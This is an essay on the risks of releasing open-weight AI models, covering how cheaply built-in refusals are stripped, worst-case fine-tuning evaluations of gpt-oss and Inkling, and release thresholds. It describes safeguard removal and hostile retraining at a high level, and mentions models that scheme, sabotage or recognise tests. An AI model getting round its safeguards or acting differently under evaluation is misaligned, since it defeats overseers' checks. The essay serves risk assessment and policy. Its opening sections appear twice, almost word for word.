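# Release restraint and disclosure for capable AI models whose safeguards can be removed

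## What changes when a capable model can be downloaded and its safeguards removed

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these billions of numbers until the model turns a user's input into something useful, and anyone who has the finished file can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models on computers they control. Meta, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others have published weights that anyone can download, run and alter, as OpenAI did for two smaller models in August 2025. These are called open-weight models. Many people call them open source, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the narrower term because most of their developers don't release the training code and data.

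The usual alternative is hosted access, where users reach the model through the developer's website or app, or through a programming interface (API) that lets other software send it requests. Some developers also let customers adjust a hosted model through the API. In all these cases the developer keeps the weights and can monitor what people do, limit it or cut them off.

Developers protect their models with built-in safeguards and service safeguards. Built-in safeguards are part of the model's weights and come from training it to refuse certain requests. Service safeguards are the protections a developer runs around a hosted model, such as filters on requests and replies, monitoring for misuse, and checks on who holds an account. Someone who downloads the weights does not get the service safeguards with them.

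Some models can act through software as well as write replies. These tool-use models run code, browse the web or operate other programs, often over many steps and without anyone approving each one.

### One request, two routes

Suppose someone with an account on a hosted model asks it for help breaking into a company's payroll system. If the developer has installed the full set of service safeguards, a filter scans the request before the model processes it. If the request gets through, the model's training should make it refuse. If the model complies anyway, another filter scans the reply, and the exchange goes into a log, where the developer's staff can connect it with the user's earlier attempts and close the account. In 2026, Anthropic banned and reported accounts after it found people using its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it used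 what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

People often get around the safeguards on hosted chatbots, and Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still succeed at a high rate against models with several layers of protection. But a developer who finds a flaw in a hosted service can fix it for every user at once.

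If the same person downloads a model of similar ability, there is no account and no log. The developer may have published filters alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes disabling them as trivial for a user, as does *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The only remaining safeguard is then the model's built-in refusal, which the user can also remove.

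### How cheap removal is, and how common

In May 2026, Financial Times journalists stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to the newspaper's article *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reprinted in The Irish Times. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. In related tests with the AI security company Alice, altered models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. Google did not dispute the finding, calling removal "a known technical challenge facing all open models", and said that it evaluates its open models before launch.

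Noam Schwartz, who runs Alice, told NPR that removing safeguards used to require a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory but can now be done on a laptop costing about 400 dollars. He sells AI security, so he has a reason to sound alarmed, but the newspaper's test is consistent with his account. The developer of one removal program also boasted to the Financial Times that he had stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Attempts to make model weights resist tampering have not made removal much more expensive so far. Casper and colleagues note that undoing a safeguard may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even in models that withstand thousands of steps of hostile retraining. Safeguards count as removable if a user can disable them this cheaply while keeping most of the model's ability.

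The altered models are easy to find. Most available counts come from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. In 2024 it listed about 600 models altered with one popular technique, and in spring 2026 it listed over 6,000, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report published by WXXI News. A few months later, CBS News found more than 8,000 under the technique's name.

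Those are counts of listings, though, and many listings are copies of one another. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts originals and copies separately. For January 2024 to early March 2026, it reports 3,471 original models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, and 8,164 compressed copies that other people had made so that the models would run on ordinary computers. People published about 89 new originals a month until late 2025, when software that automated the work appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after that.

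I would not rely on any single one of these figures. 10a Labs used a language model to sort the listings and did not check its decisions against human ones, so the error rate is unknown. The search for models covered only Hugging Face, which leaves out other hosting sites and models shared privately. Models described as having their safeguards removed may also still refuse some unsafe requests. An earlier survey by Sokhansanj (2025), which 10a Labs cites, found that altered models complied with 74.1% of them.

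## What changes when a capable model can be downloaded and its safeguards removed

An AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these billions of numbers until the model produces useful output, and anyone who has the finished file can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models on computers they control. Meta, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others have published weights that anyone can download, run and alter, as OpenAI did for two models in August 2025. Such models have open weights. Many people call them open source, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) prefer the narrower term in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* because most of the developers don't release their training code and data.

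The usual alternative is hosted access, in which people use the model through the developer's website or app, or through a programming interface (API) that lets other software send it requests. Some developers also let customers adjust a hosted model through an API. Users never receive the weights, and the developer can monitor use, limit it or cut off a user's access.

Developers protect their models in two ways. Built-in safeguards are part of the weights, because developers train the model to refuse certain requests. Service safeguards run around a hosted model and are not included when someone downloads the weights. They include filters on requests and replies, monitoring for misuse, and checks on who holds an account.

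Besides writing replies, tool-use models run code, browse the web or operate other programs, often over many steps with nobody approving each one.

### One request, two routes

When someone asks a hosted model for help breaking into a company's payroll system, the request arrives under an account. If the developer has installed the full set of service safeguards, a filter scans the request before the model processes it. If the request gets through, the model's refusal training should make it refuse. If the model complies anyway, another filter scans the reply, and the exchange is logged so that the developer's staff can connect it with the user's earlier attempts and close the account. In 2026, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards,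 according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Users can talk hosted chatbots out of their refusals, and Bengio and colleagues report that attackers' attempts to bypass safeguards still succeed at a high rate. But a developer who finds a weakness in a hosted service can fix it for every user at once.

If the same person downloads a model of similar ability, there is no account and no log. The developer may have published filters alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both describe them as trivial for a user to disable. The only remaining safeguard is the model's built-in refusal, which the user can also remove.

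### How cheap removal is, and how common

In May 2026, Financial Times journalists removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes and without specialist hardware, according to the newspaper's own account, which The Irish Times reprinted as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model answered questions on subjects that the original had refused to discuss. In tests that the newspaper ran with Alice, an AI security company, altered models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. Google called the removal of safeguards "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said that it evaluates its open models before launch.

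Removing safeguards also takes less skill than it used to. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the job once required a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that a laptop costing about $400 is now enough. He has a commercial reason to sound alarmed, but the newspaper's test is consistent with his claim. The developer of one removal program also boasted to the Financial Times that he had stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Hardening the weights has not made removal much more expensive so far. Casper and colleagues note that even when a model withstands thousands of steps of hostile retraining, the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A safeguard is removable if a user can disable it this cheaply while keeping most of the model's ability.

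People who don't want to remove a model's safeguards themselves can download a model that someone else has already altered. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, listed about 600 models altered by one popular technique in 2024 and over 6,000 in spring 2026, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report published by WXXI News. Later in 2026, CBS News found more than 8,000 listed under the technique's name.

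Those figures count listings, though, and many listings are copies of one another. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts originals and copies separately. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, it found 3,471 original models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, plus 8,164 compressed copies, most of them made by other people, in formats that run on ordinary computers. People published about 89 new originals a month until late 2025, when software appeared that automated the removal of safeguards, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

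These figures are rough, though the growth is harder to doubt than any single count. 10a Labs had a language model sort the listings and did not check its decisions against human ones, so the error rate is unknown. The search for models covered only Hugging Face, so it missed models hosted on other sites or shared privately. Safeguard removal is also a matter of degree. An earlier survey by Sokhansanj (2025), which 10a Labs cites, found that altered models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

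### Why nobody can take a release back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published that August. People download it from Hugging Face over three million times a month. If someone had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have made anyone switch to it.

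A hosting site can delete a model from its own pages. Bengio and colleagues think this helps somewhat, because it significantly hinders casual misusers. It does little to stop someone determined, who can usually find a copy elsewhere. 10a Labs counted an average of 2.4 repackaged copies of each altered original, published by other people under separate accounts and on more than one site. One account in its data had published 936 such copies. The account and its models later disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says that further copies persist elsewhere.

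The best-known case is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. The organisation behind the dataset took it down at once and published a cleaned version eight months later. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, called for the withdrawal of models trained on the old version. A Berkeley researcher asked Runway, which had uploaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Hugging Face, why the model was still there. Runway removed it days later, in August 2024. The company described this as a planned retirement of code it no longer maintained, according to the Associated Press story *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training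 source, researchers say*, carried by ABC News.

Stable Diffusion v1.5 is still available on Hugging Face. Comfy-Org, which makes software for image models, offers a copy on its *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page, and the copy's digital fingerprint matches that of Runway's original exactly. Comfy-Org's stated reason, that people want to test old models, is harmless enough, but anyone else can use the copy too. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* described the model as still circulating widely.

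Announcing a withdrawal in advance can speed up copying. When Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models made to depict real people, it gave uploaders a short period before removal. Users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

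Once a copy is running on someone's own computer, which doesn't need an internet connection, nobody else sees what it does, so harm is hard to measure as well as to stop. There is decent evidence for image models because the images themselves turn up. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) names modified open-weight image generators as the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. For text models, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. NPR relays one claim, from a pro-ISIS chat room, that a member had used an altered model to research an attack. Transformer, which is critical of careless releases, conceded in December 2025 that there were not yet many concrete examples of DeepSeek's models causing serious harm. But a lack of reports is weaker evidence that little harm has occurred when no one is in a position to report it.

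### What tool use adds

In the payroll example, a chat model with its refusals removed can explain how a break-in works, but the user still has to understand the explanation, type the commands and work out why one failed. Most would-be attackers get stuck there. A tool-use model can run the commands itself, read the error message and try something else, so it supplies the skill they lack.

How much skill a downloaded model provides depends on the model. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the first model it had found that could complete cyber tasks typically requiring over ten years of human experience, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The most advanced systems at the time could also complete, unaided, software tasks that would take a human expert over an hour. In the institute's later tests, open models were only four to seven months behind the frontier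 on cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

Tool use also widens the gap in oversight between hosted and downloaded models. A long job on a hosted service involves many requests, and each one gives the developer another chance to notice the job and stop it. The developer has no such chance when the same job runs on a private machine.

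People are already building on the altered models. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend one, and classified 411 of them, a quarter, as explicitly designed to be malicious. Cybersecurity tools made up 16% of the 1,643. The researchers describe these tools as conventional software wrapped around a model someone else had altered. Publishing a project is very different from attacking anyone, and the other three quarters could serve lawful purposes as well as harmful ones. But the software that connects an altered model to tools is as easy to copy as the model.

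### What open weights are good for

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A university, a small company or a hospital cannot pay that, but it can download a finished model and adapt it, for instance to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. It can also run the model on its own machines, so patients' records never pass through another company's servers. Bengio and colleagues list all of these benefits. Running costs tend to be lower too. Irreversibility is also part of what honest users want, because no provider can withdraw a model they hold on disk.

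Research benefits greatly because scientists can study the internal workings of a downloaded model, which a hosted service rarely allows. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls open-weight systems the "lifeblood" of open research and innovation, and adds that they reduce market concentration and let more people test for flaws.

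Even a model without safeguards has lawful users. Refusals get in the way of security researchers' work, and Hugging Face used open models to investigate a break-in after hosted ones blocked its requests. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged real risks but argued that openness helps defenders find and fix weaknesses. CBS News reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied within days that the opposite seemed at least as likely to him. Both Anthropic and the companies have a financial interest in the question.

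The developer of the removal program also makes a political argument. He objects that a handful of companies decide what everyone else may ask, and says that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would lock in their power. He may have a point about who sets the rules, even if his software is reckless.

Bengio and colleagues say that the benefits of releasing a model's weights may well outweigh the added risk if the model is too weak to be dangerous. The tradeoff is harder for capable models, because the same access that lets a hospital adapt a model also lets someone else remove its safeguards.

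### Where someone can act

Casper and colleagues sort the technical measures for open models by stage of the model's life, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. With warnings and decisions about access added, the opportunities fall into four periods:

- Before training, the developer chooses what the model learns from. Leaving hazardous material out, known as data filtering, gives a later user less to unlock.
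- Before release, the developer can measure what the model does with its refusals and filters gone (a safeguards-off test). It can also train for tamper resistance, so that undoing a safeguard takes more effort, and give defenders and governments advance notice of what is coming.
- At release, the developer decides whether to publish the weights at all. It can also widen access step by step, in a staged release, and keep the model hosted while it watches what people do with it.
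- After release, hosting sites can take down harmful versions, and researchers can trace where copies have gone and publish what they find. Defenders can prepare for attackers who have the model, whoever released it.

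## Testing a model as if its safeguards were gone

Developers usually test a model in the form they plan to release, and they count it as a good result when the model refuses a harmful request. This makes sense for a hosted model, because most people will use it in that form. But people who download a model's weights can remove its refusals, so the developer also needs to know what the model can do without them.

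A model's test scores with and without its safeguards can be far apart. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. One of OpenAI's tests consists of long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, and human experts score about 20% on it. The release version scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply and to be as good at biology as possible, and that copy scored higher than the experts.

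### Why an ordinary test gives only a lower bound

Testing the release version shows the minimum a misuser could get from the model, but not how much more a determined user could get. Even so, Wallace and colleagues note that the developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts.

Testing a model without its safeguards raises the lower bound on what it can do, because refusals no longer hide its abilities. DeepSeek, for instance, requires testers to examine release candidates without service safeguards. A worst-case fine-tuning test goes further, because the developer first fine-tunes the finished model (trains it further on chosen material) as a capable misuser might, and only then measures what it can do.

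Even testing a model this way doesn't find the upper limit of its abilities. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the models' hacking scores are probably lower bounds, because better software around the model or better ways of drawing out its abilities could raise them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

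Ordinary tests also become less informative as models grow. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, which develops open-weight models.

### Choosing the threat and the attacker

OpenAI defined the worst case using its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research, and defines a "High" level for each. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI ran the worst-case test for biology and cybersecurity. It left out AI research because it thought the model was far from High there and that a little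 more training was unlikely to change that.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

Few developers describe in detail the attacker they test against. Zhang collected every description of an attacker in twelve developers' safety policies. Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. Others mention only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and several describe nobody at all. Most major open-weight developers, such as DeepSeek, have published no such descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after release. If two developers test against different attackers, their results can't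 be compared, even when both report on the same risk.

As a remedy, Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. The work began as a master's project at Tsinghua University. Each attribute has four or five tiers, and those for money are based on what real attackers have spent, in 2026 dollars. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. By that measure, OpenAI's attacker had more money than almost any terrorist cell on record, but much less than Aum.

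The attacker's profile also determines what to test. One of Zhang's two worked examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate with months to spare, access to a university laboratory and less than $1,000. This person already knows the science, so the test should measure help with planning, and its human participants should be experts. The other is a criminal group of five with more money, more skill with AI and less than a week. They lack knowledge of their target, so the test should measure whether the model supplies it quickly. If a policy called both "moderately capable", a tester would have no reason to treat them differently.

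The same model can score differently depending on how many attempts and how much computing it gets. In its hacking tests, OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in any of twelve attempts, which already assumes some patience on the attacker's part. Wallace and colleagues roughly estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching open-source code on a private machine could fail that many times and keep going, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a company's live network probably couldn't. Zhang also cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models completed more cyber tasks when given more computing for each, so earlier tests that allowed little computing had underestimated attackers.

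With open weights, the person who modifies a model need not be the person who misuses it. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a developer's own. Since ordinary users can download a model that a professional team has altered, a cautious tester would assume that a well-funded expert modifies the model and a novice with little money uses it. The exception is the very largest models, which take so much hardware to run and retrain that, according to Tse and colleagues, the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

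### Removing refusals and adding skill

OpenAI first made a copy of gpt-oss that refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Removing the refusals alone made a large difference in biology but none in cybersecurity, because the release version had never refused the hacking tasks.

OpenAI then tried to make the compliant model more capable. For biology, it trained the model to search the web better and gave it specialist material, including practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which early experiments had shown to be its weakest point. For cybersecurity, it trained a separate copy on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles, with access to a command line and a browser. OpenAI used the same training system as for its own reasoning models, and few attackers could match that system.

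It also checked whether an attacker might gain by putting back biology that OpenAI had left out. The developer had roughly halved the amount of some biological datasets in gpt-oss's original training. When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model without that reduction, the two did about equally well in biology. Wallace and colleagues read this in two ways: the reduction had not made gpt-oss noticeably safer, and an attacker might gain little by reversing it. (Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has also compared filtered and unfiltered models.)

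### What OpenAI measured

Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for steps where a real attempt might fail, and human specialists provided the baselines. The numbers below come from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's model card. "All models" includes the worst-case version of gpt-oss and the models OpenAI compared it with.

| Test | Human baseline | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long questions on the stages of making a biological weapon | About 20% | Release version 0%; worst-case version above the baseline |
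| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% for the experts' consensus answers; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | All models between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | All models below |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | All models below |

So the model had a lot of textbook knowledge but was much weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. It also could not process images, which limits its use in a laboratory.

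The extra training did little to improve performance in cybersecurity. The score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. On one set of puzzles, the specially trained version scored within three percentage points of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models. OpenAI also ran longer exercises in five simulated computer networks, four of them easy, and no model completed any without help. Wallace and colleagues report some success when the models received hints, but the model card reports none even with hints.

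The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and gave up on approaches that were working, failures that had little to do with hacking itself. It had a browser but did not try to use it in 74% of attempts, and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. OpenAI also tried other ways of training the model and picking its best answers, but none added more than four points.

These cyber results date from the summer of 2025. By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. The zeros on the simulated networks therefore don't show what later models can do.

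### Compared with what?

OpenAI compared its worst-case versions with two kinds of model, one of which was o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and its refusals were removed for the biology tests. Worst-case gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it scored one point higher. The model card used the release version of gpt-oss instead of the near-final one, and in those results o3 leads on that test too. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four more tests with OpenAI, on which the two models scored about the same on average.

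The other comparison was with models that anyone could already download. It was meant to estimate marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. OpenAI's reference set, the existing models it chose for comparison, changed during the test. It began with DeepSeek's R1-0528, and worst-case gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than that model on SecureBio's tests. Two Chinese companies then released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added these models and concluded that gpt-oss no longer advanced the state of the art significantly, so the estimated marginal risk fell.

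This comparison was unfair to gpt-oss in one respect, because OpenAI did not give its rivals' models the same hostile training. A fairer test would probably have made gpt-oss look even less like an advance. But gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models on one biology test, the one with unpublished laboratory procedures, and Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have added a small amount of biological capability.

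OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the worst-case versions fell short of High. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release, along with threat models, safeguards and other evidence. They also warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of releases that each add only a little could reach a dangerous level without any single developer taking a large step. They expect that even small open models could reach High if progress continues.

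### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

A year later Thinking Machines, an American AI company, faced a similar decision over its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. According to its July 2026 post *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, neither was among the most capable models at the time, so the company mainly asked whether publishing their weights would add materially to the risk from open models already available.

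The developer's own staff tested what the models knew about hacking and about biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could put that knowledge to use. Staff also tried ordinary harmful requests, including some in which the model operates software. A third set of tests paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. Inkling performed in line with other open models on all three sets of tests.

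Four outside organisations had access to the models before release. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the models recognised that they were being tested. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including children.

Thinking Machines reports that, in each area, outside testers found either no ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk over existing open models, or safeguards no weaker than those of existing open models. The second finding is much less reassuring, because the safeguards on all these models can be removed.

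Thinking Machines then trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. These versions gave no new help with dangerous tasks and remained comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make harm easier. It accepts that the balance will change as its models approach the frontier.

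The main difference from OpenAI's study is that OpenAI, after removing the refusals, also trained for skill in biology and hacking, whereas the fine-tuning that Thinking Machines describes was for compliance only. Inkling's test was therefore closer to a safeguards-off test than to a full worst-case one. It is hard to say how much this matters. In OpenAI's study, most of the gain in biology came from compliance and the browser, and training specifically for hacking hardly helped. If that holds for other models, a test with compliance training alone would find much of what a full worst-case test would. But the result comes from one developer's study of one model, which had already had extensive training in using tools, and a less thoroughly trained model might have more room to improve.

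Thinking Machines tested for a wider range of risks than OpenAI, with outside tests of risks such as sabotage and self-harm. But OpenAI published its attacker's budget, baselines and results in enough detail for others to challenge them, while Thinking Machines' post contains no scores.

### From one company's test to a standard

OpenAI ran its test voluntarily, but Tse and colleagues consider worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before any release of frontier open weights. Their framework applies only to models whose risky abilities approach or match the current frontier.

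They also want auditors to have access to the model's weights and internal workings, since an outsider who can only type prompts can't make the modifications that matter. These include fine-tuning the model, combining it with others and compressing it, and safeguards that survive one modification may fail under another.

Developers should test more capable models more thoroughly. A model that exceeds the best hosted models warrants the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them can have a simpler evaluation. Developers should test again when something material changes, such as the training data, the model's ability to use tools or the release plan. Otherwise, a company could rely on last year's result for a model that can now run code.

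The framework's rule for interpreting the score is that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because more people can alter it and nobody can supervise them. How much lower depends partly on how well society could absorb the harm, but Tse and colleagues give no number and leave it to judgment. Z.AI also has an interest in where such limits are set, although a company like it would be unlikely to choose a stricter rule for open models than for hosted ones out of convenience.

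### What the test can miss

The most obvious danger is that the testers don't try hard enough or lack the skill. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was fairly small and contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. The software around the model was also basic, and earlier work had shown that having one model delegate tasks to others can produce better results. Test results are also harder to trust because frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Tse and colleagues note.

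OpenAI replies that it tried several methods with its best tools and that cybersecurity scores barely changed. This is decent evidence, but curves showing scores levelling off as effort rises would make it stronger. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in its review of the method (METR, 2025) that it asked for such curves for both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI published them for one evaluation.

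A harder problem is that people may still be using a model years after its developer tested it, with software and training methods that did not exist at the time. This could matter for the gpt-oss hacking results, for example. A model that loses track of time or drops a promising approach might do much better inside a program that keeps notes and reminds it what it was doing, and the original test can't measure that improvement.

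Two things make this problem less serious. First, an attacker who wants more ability may simply download a newer, better model. Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, for example, had caught up with gpt-oss before it was released. Improving an old model matters most when it was far ahead of other open models at release. Second, OpenAI tried training gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful solutions, and it did not help. Still, METR points to a route that nobody tested. A biology start-up might heavily retrain the model for legitimate purposes and publish the result, which others could then build on. OpenAI's definition of the attacker excluded this route.

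Retesting after release is still worth doing because, if a model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, defenders at least know what they face. Tse and colleagues say that everyone else then has to take over mitigation from the developer.

Doing well on a benchmark is also different from carrying out an attack. Someone can answer questions about laboratory procedures well and still fail in a laboratory, while a model with mediocre scores might help a novice past the one step that had stopped them. Trials with people test this more directly. Zhang describes one from March 2026, in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search. The trial measured what people and models can do together, but it tested their answers to tasks, not whether they could build a weapon.

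Wallace and colleagues argue that a model that fails in a simplified network lacks skills it would need in a real one, but that success there doesn't prove a model is dangerous. This reasoning supports OpenAI's conclusion on hacking better than its conclusion on biology, where the model already matched or beat experts on some tests.

### Who judges the result

In both cases the company that wanted to release the model also chose the tests, the comparison models and the level of risk it would accept. OpenAI brought in METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang as outside reviewers. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent.

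METR's account shows how limited its role was. OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR reviewed the method but did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its write-up. METR says its conclusions did not change, but that OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one.

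METR's most important complaint was about the High level. o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so a lot depended on the fourth, which involved finding errors in published procedures. METR asked OpenAI to say what scores would count as High and why. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them. It did fix faults in the fourth test and add the one with unpublished procedures, on which o3 also scored below the experts.

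ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* as a poster in 2026, so academic reviewers have looked at the work too. They judge whether a paper is sound but have no say in whether a company should publish a model.

OpenAI had the training system and data to push gpt-oss harder than almost anyone else could. If outsiders with less of both had run the whole test, they might have found a lower maximum capability and judged the model safer than it was. It would be sensible for the developer to do the training and for outsiders, with full access to the altered model, to check the work and compare the scores with a limit set beforehand. METR says developers should ideally publish their limits and keep them the same from one release to the next. If new tests make that difficult, it suggests sharing updated limits with the public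 or outside reviewers before running the tests.

The usual answer to this uncertainty is to leave a wide safety margin, which also requires a fixed limit. A test may miss some of a model's abilities, and later tools may draw out more. A developer can allow for both by releasing only models that score well below its red line, the level of risk that a release must not reach. The safety margin is the distance between the model's score and that line. OpenAI published the scores for gpt-oss but not the thresholds, so nobody outside the company can work out how large the margin was.

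## Setting the conditions for releasing weights

After testing a model without its safeguards, a developer has to decide which results would mean keeping the weights private. The developer can compare the model with a reference set of other models and allow release if the marginal risk is small, or set a red line and withhold any model that reaches it, regardless of what other models can already do.

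The two rules can conflict. When all the open models are weak, a new one may be far ahead of them and still harmless, so it fails the comparison but stays below the red line. Once somebody has published a dangerous model, releasing another that is just as dangerous adds little risk, so the second model passes the comparison even though it crosses the red line.

Developers can also combine a capability threshold with a comparison to other open models. OpenAI judged that gpt-oss was below its High capability level and was not a significant advance on other open models. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of some of the most widely used open models, makes the comparison first and uses the result to decide how much further scrutiny a model gets.

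### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on the evening of 3 December 2026. A year earlier, Transformer had criticised the company for not making clear whether it had tested its v3.2 model for safety. 程 (2026) gives the fullest account of the 12-page summary in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. The file was no longer on DeepSeek's website by 4 December, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). The news site gave no reason for the removal, so it is unclear whether the policy still applies in this form.

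DeepSeek assesses four kinds of risk: large-scale cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For chemical and biological weapons, the company asks whether a model makes any stage easier, from design to use. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or highly influential decision-makers. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) lists some of the behaviour DeepSeek counts as loss of control, including self-replication, deception, seeking power and building other AI models unprompted.

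In each area, DeepSeek's staff ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also shows an inclination to. That distinction is useful for assessing loss of control, where the danger may come from an unaltered model. It is much less useful for assessing misuse, because someone who downloads the weights can train the model to behave differently.

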